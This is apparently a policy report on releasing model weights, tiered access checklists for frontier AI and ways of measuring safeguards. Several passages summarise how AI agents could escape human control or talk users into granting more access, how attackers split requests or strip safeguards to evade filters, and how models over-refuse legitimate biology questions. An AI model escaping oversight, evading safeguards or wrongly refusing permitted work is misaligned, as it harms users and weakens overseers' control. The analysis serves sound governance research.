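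Harm comes partly from opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and mostly act when access is easy. Harm also depends on the gap between what sophisticated attackers can do and what defenders can do. The gap widens when these attackers get the model or an adequate substitute, and narrows when defenders get one. It narrows further when many independent defenders take part, because they protect different software and organisations.

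Each group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, so it waits 1/λ years on average. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If q is how much the model adds to the group's abilities, then publishing the weights immediately adds, at time t,

q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers have a λ of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a λ of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. These values give the following results after one year.

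| Group | Usefulness of the model (q) | Chance of a substitute without publication | Capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.10 | 61% | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 0.95 | 50% | 0.47 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Not specified | Close to 0% | Nearly all of q |

Publication adds slightly more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers, even though the model is more useful to the attackers. This result depends on defenders being slower to find substitutes. In another of Commey's examples, the model is equally useful to both groups, but attackers have a λ of 0.2 and defenders have a λ of 1.5, so publication adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers.

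Early access for defenders scores best in the baseline, at −1.07, when benefits, misuse and permanent losses are included. Publication with safeguards scores −1.11, hosted access −1.46, and publication with minimal restrictions −1.96. The best early-access period is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year limit.

Early access helps defenders only if they deploy protection before attackers find a substitute. With the baseline values, the chance of this is 60% for a six-month early-access period and 72% for 1.72 years, so most of the advantage comes early. If defenders need an average of two years to deploy protection and attackers need only three months to find a substitute, a one-year period has an 11% chance of success, and extending it indefinitely would hardly raise that chance.

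### When withholding does more harm than good

The simplest case is a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights doesn't reduce what that state can do, but it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey shows that publication with safeguards is then better than hosted access if

added benefits + harm prevented by defenders − added misuse > ρ × added one-time loss

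In the baseline, the added benefits are worth 0.26 a year, the added misuse costs 0.21, and the right-hand side is 0.13, so publication is better if defenders use the model to prevent more than about 0.08 units of harm a year. If opportunistic misuse were twice as harmful, defenders would have to prevent about 0.29 units a year. Even when the most dangerous attacker already has a substitute, the presence of many less skilled attackers can still justify withholding the weights.

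Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. All the values are illustrative and the results depend on the ranges chosen, so these shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, hosted access was best in 32.3% of cases.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affected the results more than how quickly attackers found substitutes. Hosted access was the best option in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. That share fell only from 25.3% in the quarter where attackers found substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. A developer that justifies publication by arguing that spies will get the technology anyway therefore ignores opportunistic misuse, a very important part of the calculation.

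The baseline assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. That estimate may be too optimistic. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an unskilled attacker can download one.

### The release memorandum

Commey proposes that developers write a release memorandum that covers:

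- the period over which they are judging the decision
- the groups that the decision affects
- each group's chance of access with and without the release
- the evidence for how well each group could turn access into harm or protection
- the events that would reopen the decision

These events include the release of new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed safeguards, and a failure to put promised protections in place.

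Under the memorandum, developers would have to explain whom a restriction delays. But its last item is much more useful after a decision to withhold weights than after a decision to publish them, because a developer can later release a model it held back but can't recall published weights if people remove the safeguards. Publishing should therefore require stronger evidence than waiting.

Developers would also have to guess many of the numbers. Nobody has measured how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, or how many people would misuse a model only if it were easy to download. A company could choose guesses that justify whichever option suits its business, since hosted access protects subscription revenue and open release can undercut a competitor's product.

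### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Open weights let researchers study a model without the developer's permission. Schwarz's danger probes, for example, depended on access to the models' internal activity. Local copies can also keep working when an AI provider's safeguards mistakenly block legitimate work, as in Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. The team used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so the sensitive evidence never went to an outside AI provider.

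Another argument for releasing weights is that it spreads power. When Meta released the small model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against letting a few companies or institutions control superintelligence, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta benefits commercially when others build on its models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Customers with open weights can change hosting companies or keep using a version they like.

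Open models can also be much cheaper. Commey reports UK AI Security Institute estimates that one long cybersecurity test costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But poorer users may not be able to run the largest models themselves. The smaller gpt-oss model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which some laptops have, while the developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips. Publishing the weights of a model that size helps poorer users mainly if other companies host it cheaply.

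The best argument for restricting model weights is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. This matters most for frontier models, where no open model has the same abilities, so the marginal risk could be large. According to MAIAM, NTIA found too little evidence in 2024 to justify restricting open weights, but it recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act as capabilities grew. Similarly, TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

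Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026 but kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, citing security and performance.

Muse Spark Open received extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). In Meta's own results, it scored 76.4 on one coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July. This suggests that the release added little to what attackers could already do with code. However, a coding score doesn't measure dangerous abilities, and Muse Spark Open did better than Kimi K3 on a test of using software tools.

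Restriction also becomes less effective as open models catch up. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Commey cautions that the evidence on longer tasks comes from only a few tests, and that the gap between open and closed models differs from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute.

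OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap between open and closed models stays the same, open models could match Astra between January and April 2027. Keeping Astra's weights private would then give defenders only a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers could use a similar model without monitoring.

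## How tiered criteria for frontier systems could be designed

The designer of a tiered checklist has to make six choices: what starts a review; whether the tiers sort models, users or uses; how the answers combine; who gives them; who checks them; and how a decision ends or changes. Three laws add variations to the cases discussed so far. The European Union's AI Act regulates both powerful models and risky uses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish their own safety rules since January 2026. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits.

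| Scheme | What starts a review | What the tiers sort | How the answers combine | Who answers and who checks | How a decision ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research boards | A study on people | Uses | Decision tree | Researchers answer, a board checks | Researchers get reasons for a refusal and can respond |
| Canada's questionnaire | Software that helps decide people's cases | Uses | Points | The department answers, a peer reviewer checks from Level II up | The department answers again before launch |
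| OpenAI's capability thresholds | A new model | Models | Each danger counts separately | OpenAI does both | OpenAI's board can reverse a decision |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | An application | Users and uses | Unpublished | The applicant answers, OpenAI checks | No published appeal |
| US pre-release review | A classified level of cyber ability | Models | Secret | Officials test the model | Up to 30 days, no known appeal |
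| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by officials | Models | One number, then judgement | The developer notifies, officials check | The developer can ask for reassessment after six months |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Models and developers | Most duties need both | The developer answers, no auditor has to check | The developer reviews its rules yearly |
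| Illinois's SB 315 | A frontier model and $500 million in revenue | Models and developers | The audit duty needs both | The developer answers, an independent auditor checks | A new audit every year |

Rating the model shows how much harm is possible, but it can't tell a defender from an attacker who uses the same model. Checking users is better at telling them apart, though a verified employee can still be careless or dishonest. Sorting by use is the fairest method because it doesn't restrict harmless work, but people can easily misdescribe what they are doing.

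A checklist for a frontier model probably needs to cover the model's rating, the intended use and the user, in that order. The rating should determine whether further questions are needed. The use should come next, because most people want nothing dangerous. Reviewers need to know who the user is only when the same task could serve a good or a bad purpose. Daybreak broadly follows this order. The June export controls on Anthropic's models started with nationality, so they shut out people whose work nobody had examined.

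### One number or a list of factors

The EU AI Act combines a numerical threshold with a list of extra duties. The duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

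A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the group, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used in training, or a stand-in such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
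- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Only the fourth and fifth criteria in Annex XIII come close to describing what a model can do. The first three mostly measure size, and the last two measure popularity. Popularity matters because a fault in a widely used model affects many people, but a model with 50 users could still help one of them make a weapon. The annex also doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so a developer below the threshold can't calculate whether the Commission will add its model to the tier.

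SB 53 uses only numerical thresholds. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that develops such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that exceed both thresholds. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are, though it is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork.

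Suppose a start-up with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes the model poses systemic risk, while California requires little more than a public report at launch and reports of serious incidents. A second company uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a general-purpose model that is unusually good with genetic sequences. This model is below both thresholds, and only the EU's list gives officials a way to reach it. In the text of the law in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

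Fixed numerical thresholds also become outdated. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

De Mooy proposes that the federal review use a published number backed by tests for dangerous abilities, and this approach would probably suit these laws too. A short list of criteria should remain for exceptions. Officials who use it should have to tell the developer in writing which criterion the model met. Otherwise, the list becomes almost as unpredictable as the White House's secret framework.

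### Exemptions for minor uses

The Act sorts uses as well as models. It treats AI in certain fields, such as hiring, education and migration, as high-risk, and then lets some of these systems out again. Under Article 6(3), a system escapes the class if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights and does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
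- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make

A system that profiles people stays in the high-risk class whatever its task. For example, a program that converts job applications to a single format could be exempt, but one that predicts which applicants will perform well could not.

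These exemptions spare useful work that only happens to be in a sensitive field. Their weakness is that the company decides for itself whether it qualifies, though it must record its reasons before selling the system. Canadian departments similarly decide for themselves whether their software only applies clear rules. "Preparatory" can also be read broadly. A tool that summarises an asylum claim prepares for an official's decision, but the official may never notice what the summary left out.

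Nobody knows how companies will use these exemptions, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

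### Two checklists for AI agents

Most of these criteria describe a model before it is connected to other systems. An agent's danger also depends on what it can access and whether anyone monitors it. Two checklists address access and monitoring in very different ways.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* about AI systems that escape effective human direction. The outcomes they consider range from mishaps that people can easily contain to human extinction. Because researchers understand little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control, the checklist concentrates on three things that the people deploying an agent can decide:

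- **Deployment context:** is the setting high-stakes, such as a power grid, the military or AI research, and could a failure spread to connected systems?
- **Affordances:** these are the resources and opportunities through which the agent can affect the world. Does it need each one for its task, and what else could it do with it?
- **Permissions:** these are the authorisations to use the affordances. What is the minimum that the task needs, and do the benefits of granting more outweigh the loss of human oversight?

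Reviewers should also consider whether a very advanced agent could talk a poorly informed user into giving it more of either.

The second checklist, from *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), produces a score by rating an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 factors. Five cover the agent's freedom and power: how closely people supervise it, how widely its decisions apply, whether its actions chain together, what it is allowed to do, and whether it controls other agents. The other seven cover the systems it reaches, how many people a failure would affect, its memory, whether anyone can undo its actions, how sensitive its data is, whether it could do harm by combining information, and how data could leak.

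An agent is low-risk only if every factor scores 1. A score of 3 on any factor, or full autonomy, makes it high-risk. All other agents are medium-risk. Low-risk agents need documentation and activity logs. Medium-risk agents also need limits on their behaviour and a way to switch them off. High-risk agents need outside validation and perhaps the board's approval.

ARC also averages the 12 scores and treats an average of 1.5 or more as a sign of medium risk. This never changes the tier, because the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one factor scores 2 or more, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium-risk. In practice, ARC is another version of the "high water mark" rule and likewise tends to put cases in higher tiers. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues scored, four were high-risk and three were medium-risk, including a tool that only suggests the next line of code.

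One of those scores also shows how much the result depends on who fills in the form. ARC defines transaction agents as systems that can carry out financial or commercial actions, and it gives its top authority score to "full transaction execution authority". Yet the typical transaction agent got a 1 for authority, meaning it can only read or advise, and was rated medium-risk. A 3 would have made it high-risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may score the same system differently.

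An imaginary purchasing agent shows how results on the two checklists change as autonomy grows. At first it reads a public price list and recommends a supplier when an employee asks. It keeps no memory and scores 1 on everything. The company then lets it place orders while an employee watches. Its authority score rises from 1 to 3, which moves it straight to the highest tier, even if it only buys printer paper. Finally, it orders overnight with nobody watching, deals directly with suppliers' computers and remembers past purchases. Supervision, system reach and memory now score 3, but the agent is already in the highest tier, so its tier doesn't change.

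The *Playbook* gives the company more to do at each step. Before letting the agent place any orders, the company would ask whether the agent needs a connection to the payment system or could fill a basket for an employee to approve. If the agent needs the connection, the company would find out what else it allows, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and block those other actions. A permission could limit the agent's spending to $200 a day with approved suppliers. Before letting the agent work overnight, the company would compare the hours saved with the errors that an employee might have caught, and check whether one wrong order could trigger others.

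An organisation can use ARC to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs. The *Playbook*'s questions should come first because they help reduce the danger before anyone assigns a tier. ARC would be more useful if small, reversible payments scored 2.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too strict. They cite software that records and summarises medical consultations, which they credit with large gains in efficiency and which Britain's health service introduced despite features that ARC would rate as high-risk. They reply that early warnings lead developers to build safeguards and that products which ignore good governance won't survive stricter laws. That may be true, but they offer no evidence for it, and their example supports the objection at least as well as it supports their reply.

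### Who answers and who checks

As in Canada, the people who answer the questions usually gain from a mild rating. A checker can correct for this, but how well depends largely on whose standard the checker applies and who chose the checker.

Under SB 53, large developers write their own standards. Their published frameworks must describe, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, their safeguards and their use of outside evaluators, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). They must also review the framework yearly, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The public can't obtain these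 summaries and incident reports under the state's records law, according to a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped this and other requirements to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without outside verification, officials may enforce the law only against fairly blatant violations.

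The slogan for California's approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Scott Singer and colleagues defended the approach in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice. They argue that strict rules written too early could entrench bad methods, while waiting could expose people to serious harm. A law that makes companies disclose evidence gives legislators a basis for later rules.

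The report presents several decisions as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail may matter most for verification, since an official can easily check a promise to run three named tests before every launch but can't check a promise to test models "appropriately".

Illinois requires developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party for a compliance audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither California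 nor New York has such a requirement. New York's legislature had passed one, but it was dropped from the law during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The Illinois audits check whether a company keeps its own promises. Suppose one developer promises to test for dangerous abilities every month and does so in ten of the twelve months, while another promises to test "when appropriate" and tests once that year. The first fails that part of its audit and the second passes. Such audits therefore give developers a reason to promise less. A minimum standard set by the state would remove much of that incentive.

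It also matters who hires the auditor. Two California laws from September 2026 partly address this. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would impair their judgement. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but one allows an audit to reduce a company's liability for harm.

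A company can still drop an auditor it finds too strict. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. There are also few independent experts. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives developers' reports.

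Recommendations from California's government in November 2026 would address both weaknesses. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown. CalMatters reports that the expert panel wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. None of this is law yet, as Wiblin, who is campaigning for the plan, stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

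Having the state assign auditors is the most valuable of these ideas because it would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. It would also give state officials some of the power over companies that people distrust in the federal review, so the state should publish its standards and the reasons for its decisions.

### When decisions expire

An approval that was right when it was given can become wrong if the company connects the agent to a new database or an update makes the model far more capable. Liu and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment whenever an agent's abilities, tools or setting change, but this relies on somebody noticing the change. A good checklist therefore also needs reviews at fixed intervals to catch changes that nobody reported, with shorter intervals in the higher tiers.

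People also need a way to challenge refusals. The EU lets a developer ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new and detailed reasons. US research boards must explain a rejection in writing and let the researcher respond. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish any comparable right for their access programmes.

### An illustrative three-tier checklist

The checklist below is an untested illustration with invented deadlines. It is meant for a hosted frontier model that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Models with public weights would need different rules, because their developers couldn't enforce these.

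**Tier 1: open use**

- Entry: any account, for any task outside a published list of sensitive tasks
- Factors: the task, and whether an agent could do something irreversible without asking
- Decision deadline: immediate, with a weaker model answering blocked requests
- Appeal: the user can report a mistaken block, and a person examines repeated reports within five working days
- Review date: the developer revises the list every three months

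**Tier 2: verified use**

- Entry: tasks that could protect people or harm them, such as analysing malicious software
- Added factors: identity, and evidence of permission or oversight
- Decision deadline: five working days, after which anyone with a confirmed identity gets 30 days of temporary access
- Appeal: written reasons, a chance to add evidence, and a second reviewer within ten working days
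- Review date: after a year, or sooner if the user's work or the model changes

**Tier 3: supervised use**

- Entry: tasks where one wrong approval could do severe or irreversible damage, such as attacking a live system
- Added factors: direct confirmation from the system's owner or an oversight body, the agent's tools and permissions, and a tested way to stop it
- Decision deadline: 20 working days for a new applicant and two for each later project, with no access until the developer decides
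- Appeal: a panel that the developer does not appoint, within 20 working days
- Review date: the end of the project, or after six months if that comes first

The task determines the tier, and each factor is then a condition the applicant must meet. Applicants cannot make up for missing permission with excellent record-keeping, as they might under a points system. An unanswered question counts as a condition not yet met, so applicants have a reason to find the answer.

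Each factor lengthens the review, so each needs a reason. Looking at the task requires nothing from users and spares most of them any questions. Even the lowest tier should check for irreversible actions, because an agent can do lasting damage in ordinary work, for instance by deleting a company's only copy of its accounts, and a request for confirmation takes seconds. An identity check deters people who plan a crime much more than people who don't. Evidence of permission is needed because a request can't prove by itself that the user has permission. A client's contract should count as much as an employer's letter, or the rule would exclude people who work alone.

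Only Tier 3 includes direct confirmation, because it guards against forged documents but takes other people's time. The limits on tools and permissions come from the *Playbook* and reduce the damage if the reviewers or the model get something wrong. Reviewers should see a test of the stop control because a documented control may still be slow in an emergency, as OpenAI found in September.

The checklist leaves out the applicant's nationality and the size of their organisation. Reviewers would learn little about a particular task from either, and using either as a criterion would exclude many honest people.

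The deadlines work only if the developer employs enough reviewers. If 10,000 people a year applied for Tier 2 and each application took half an hour, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, roughly the work of three full-time employees, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Missing a deadline has different consequences in the two upper tiers because a wrong approval in Tier 2 usually does limited harm and the developer can withdraw it, while one in Tier 3 might do irreparable damage.

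### Three people use the checklist

A hospital researcher wants to know why a virus no longer responds to a drug. Summarising published papers and interpreting a patient's symptoms are Tier 1 tasks, so the researcher can use the model for them without answering any questions. Comparing mutations in samples from patients is a Tier 2 task, because the same analysis could help someone make a virus harder to treat. For this, the researcher must prove their identity, and the hospital's safety committee must confirm the project. If they later ask the model to design a virus that resists a newer drug, the request falls under Tier 3. The committee would have to confirm that work separately, and the developer may well refuse. A refusal wouldn't affect the researcher's access to the lower tiers.

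A freelance security tester has a contract to examine a shop's website. With the contract and an identity check, the tester gets Tier 2 access and can look for flaws in a copy of the site. Trying an attack on the real site requires Tier 3. The shop confirms the dates and the list of servers, and the developer limits the agent to those servers. The first approval could take 20 working days, which is too long for a two-week job, so a new freelancer might lose the contract to a larger firm that already has access. The two-day limit for later projects reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it. A tester whose client insists on secrecy could not get past Tier 2.

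Anonymous users can ask how a known flaw works and how to repair it. If they ask for a working attack, they get an answer from the weaker model and a notice explaining how to apply for Tier 2. The checklist's rules are the same whether the user is a criminal or a dissident who wants to test their own phone and has good reason not to give a name. A trusted organisation could vouch for the dissident without revealing their name to the developer, but a criminal might deceive the organisation into vouching for them.

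The strongest objection to the checklist is that only people who are honest about their task would face its hardest questions. The tier depends on a classifier recognising what the user wants. In the studies of cyber and biology safeguards, detectors often blocked legitimate work and missed harmful requests in harmless wording. An attacker could split a job into innocent-looking pieces and stay in Tier 1, while the freelancer waits 20 days. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, and finds that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. The list of sensitive tasks would therefore have gaps from the start.

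Monitoring across many requests could catch some attacks that are split into pieces, and splitting an attack takes skill that many would-be attackers lack. The objection is much more serious for skilled attackers, who can also steal an approved account or use an open model. Against them, the upper tiers are worth having mainly if they give defenders better tools sooner, which is a good reason to keep the deadlines short.

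## How to test whether tiered criteria stop misuse without losing good uses

Nobody has tested the three-tier checklist described above, so its deadlines and entry rules are guesses. A developer that adopted it would have to collect more information than most schemes do to find out how good those guesses were. Approval rates leave out people who never applied, and a count of blocked requests combines those from attackers with those from doctors and students.

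### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate requests or applicants refused, as a share of all legitimate ones | Somebody independent has to judge which were legitimate |
| Missed misuse | Harmful requests or applicants let through, as a share of all harmful ones | Nobody knows how many got through unnoticed |
| Time to decision | Days from starting an application to having usable access | Company records usually begin at submission |
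| People who never apply | Eligible people who need the tier but don't apply, as a share of all who need it | They leave no records |
| Differences between groups | The measures above, for equally qualified applicants from each group | Applicants are rarely alike in everything else |
| Moves to less guarded models | Refused or deterred users who do the same task elsewhere, as a share of all refused or deterred users | A developer can't see what people do on other models |

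Each rate needs the right denominator, because a company could truthfully publish whichever figure looked best. Suppose 990 legitimate and 10 dangerous people apply for access, and reviewers refuse 45 of the legitimate applicants and 5 of the dangerous ones. They have wrongly refused only 4.5% of legitimate applicants, but 90% of their refusals were mistakes and half of the dangerous applicants got access.

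Time to decision should include the applicant's preparation, which took about three times as long as the approval in the hospital project that went through 14 review boards. It should also include undecided applications, because otherwise a company could improve its average by never deciding the hard cases.

Differences in approval rates between groups are easy to misread. If reviewers approve 90% of large firms and 60% of freelancers, the reason may be that the freelancers asked for riskier access. The same gap among applicants with equivalent contracts and tasks would be much stronger evidence of unfair treatment.

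Blocking harmful requests prevents less misuse when users switch to other models. If a developer blocks 95 harmful requests, but 60 of the senders turn to an open model that helps half of them, the blocks have prevented only 65 harmful answers.

### An invented example of a verified tier

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier stops 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It therefore misses 5 harmful requests and blocks 19,998 legitimate ones. More than 99% of the blocks are mistakes, even though the classifier sounds accurate.

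The developer then opens a verified tier with a more lenient classifier. Users who send 60% of the legitimate requests move to this tier, and the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.2% of those requests. Five of the harmful requests also enter the tier, and the classifier stops half of them.

- **Wrongful blocks:** the verified tier has about 1,200 (0.2% of 599,940) and the ordinary tier has about 7,999 (2% of 399,960), so the total is about 9,199.
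- **Missed misuse:** the verified tier misses 2.5 on average (half of 5) and the ordinary tier misses 4.75 (5% of 95), so the total is 7.25.

Wrongful blocks fall by about 10,800, and misses rise by 2.25. The developer avoids about 4,800 wrongful blocks for each additional miss, so the tier is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than 4,800 wrongful blocks.

If a wrongful block wastes 15 minutes and an hour of the user's time is worth $50, then 4,800 blocks cost $60,000. Most misses probably do far less damage than that, because most people who ask for something harmful never carry it out. But suppose a miss could lead to a disaster costing $10 billion. If one miss in a million did, the average miss would cost $10,000 and the tier would be a good idea, but at one in 10,000 the average would be $1 million and the tier would be a bad idea. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at Fable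 5's launch for this kind of reason.

The result also depends heavily on how many harmful requests get into the verified tier. If 20 got in instead of 5, misses would rise by 9, and the developer would avoid only about 1,200 wrongful blocks per additional miss.

A verified tier can also reduce both errors if the developer makes the ordinary tier stricter. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which a stricter classifier stops 98% of harmful requests in the ordinary tier and wrongly blocks 4% of legitimate ones.

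| | One tier | Verified tier added | Verified tier added, ordinary tier stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks | 19,998 | 9,199 | 17,198 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 7.25 | 4.4 |
| Wrongful block rate for unverified users | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The totals in the last column are better than those for one tier, but unverified users now face twice as many wrongful blocks. If these users are mostly students, freelancers and people in countries where identity checks work badly, the average does not show a real loss. The developer should therefore report results by group.

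The example leaves out the time people spend getting verified. If 10,000 people each took half an hour, verification would take 5,000 hours. Avoiding 10,800 blocks per million requests saves about 2,700 hours, so the tier would save time overall only after nearly two million requests.

A developer would also find it harder to measure how many harmful requests it misses than how many legitimate requests it blocks. Experts could check a random sample of 1,000 blocked requests and get a good estimate of how many were legitimate. But a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would probably contain none of the five misses. To estimate misses, the developer needs test requests that it already knows are harmful.

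### An attempt to measure selective access in biology

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) used questions of this kind to test whether an added safeguard could block risky biology requests while leaving most legitimate ones alone. Each question went first to a commercial model, which might refuse it. If the model answered, a separate program called a controller could allow the answer, add a warning, remove parts of it or refuse. Mahato counted every outcome except an allowed answer as an intervention, including a refusal by the model itself.

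Mahato reported two figures. The burden is the share of legitimate questions that met an intervention. Selectivity is the intervention rate for risky questions minus the rate for harmless questions on the same topics. A system that blocks everything has a burden of 100% and a selectivity of zero. Selectivity also splits into two parts:

total selectivity = selectivity of the model's own refusals + selectivity added by the controller

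The main test paired each of two models with each of three controllers. To pass, a pair had to show with statistical confidence that its burden was at most 20% and its selectivity was above zero. Two of the six pairs passed, both using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with selectivity of 51.1 and 55.3 percentage points. But Opus alone reached 55.3 points. It refused every risky question before any reached a controller, so one controller added nothing and the other lowered selectivity by 4.3 points. An evaluator who looked only at the final outcomes would have credited the controllers with selectivity that came from Opus.

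The two combinations also passed partly because the 20% burden limit applied to routine laboratory tasks. They intervened on at most 3.7% of those tasks, but on 44.7% and 48.9% of harmless questions that matched the risky ones in topic. Mahato therefore ran another test with 104 new pairs of questions and applied the limit to the harmless question in each pair.

| | Opus alone | With an AI moderator | With a word-based filter |
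|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on risky questions | 88.5% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Interventions on harmless questions | 29.8% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| Selectivity, in percentage points | 58.7 | 48.1 | 61.5 |

Both combinations distinguished risky questions from harmless ones, but neither met the 20% limit, so the study did not confirm selective access. A larger sample would probably not have changed this, because the measured rates were well above the limit. A better controller wouldn't have helped either, because controllers can add interventions but can't undo the model's refusals, and Opus alone refused 29.8% of the harmless questions.

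The word-based filter caught three more risky questions than Opus alone without blocking any more harmless ones, but three is too few to show that it would do so again. The labels came with the test set, and no independent experts had confirmed them. Mahato planned to repeat the test on another company's model, but the model was unavailable, and the rules fixed beforehand did not allow a substitute.

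Mahato also tried to use AI graders to check whether the delivered answers still contained dangerous information. The graders judged known changes to answers correctly between 36.1% and 59.4% of the time, below the required 90%. The study therefore measured which requests received an intervention, not how much danger the interventions removed. Its controllers were simple examples, so the results don't show how well a company's full defences work.

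### Why grading safety frameworks does not measure effects

Reading a company's rules is much easier than testing its safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the documents in which 12 AI companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

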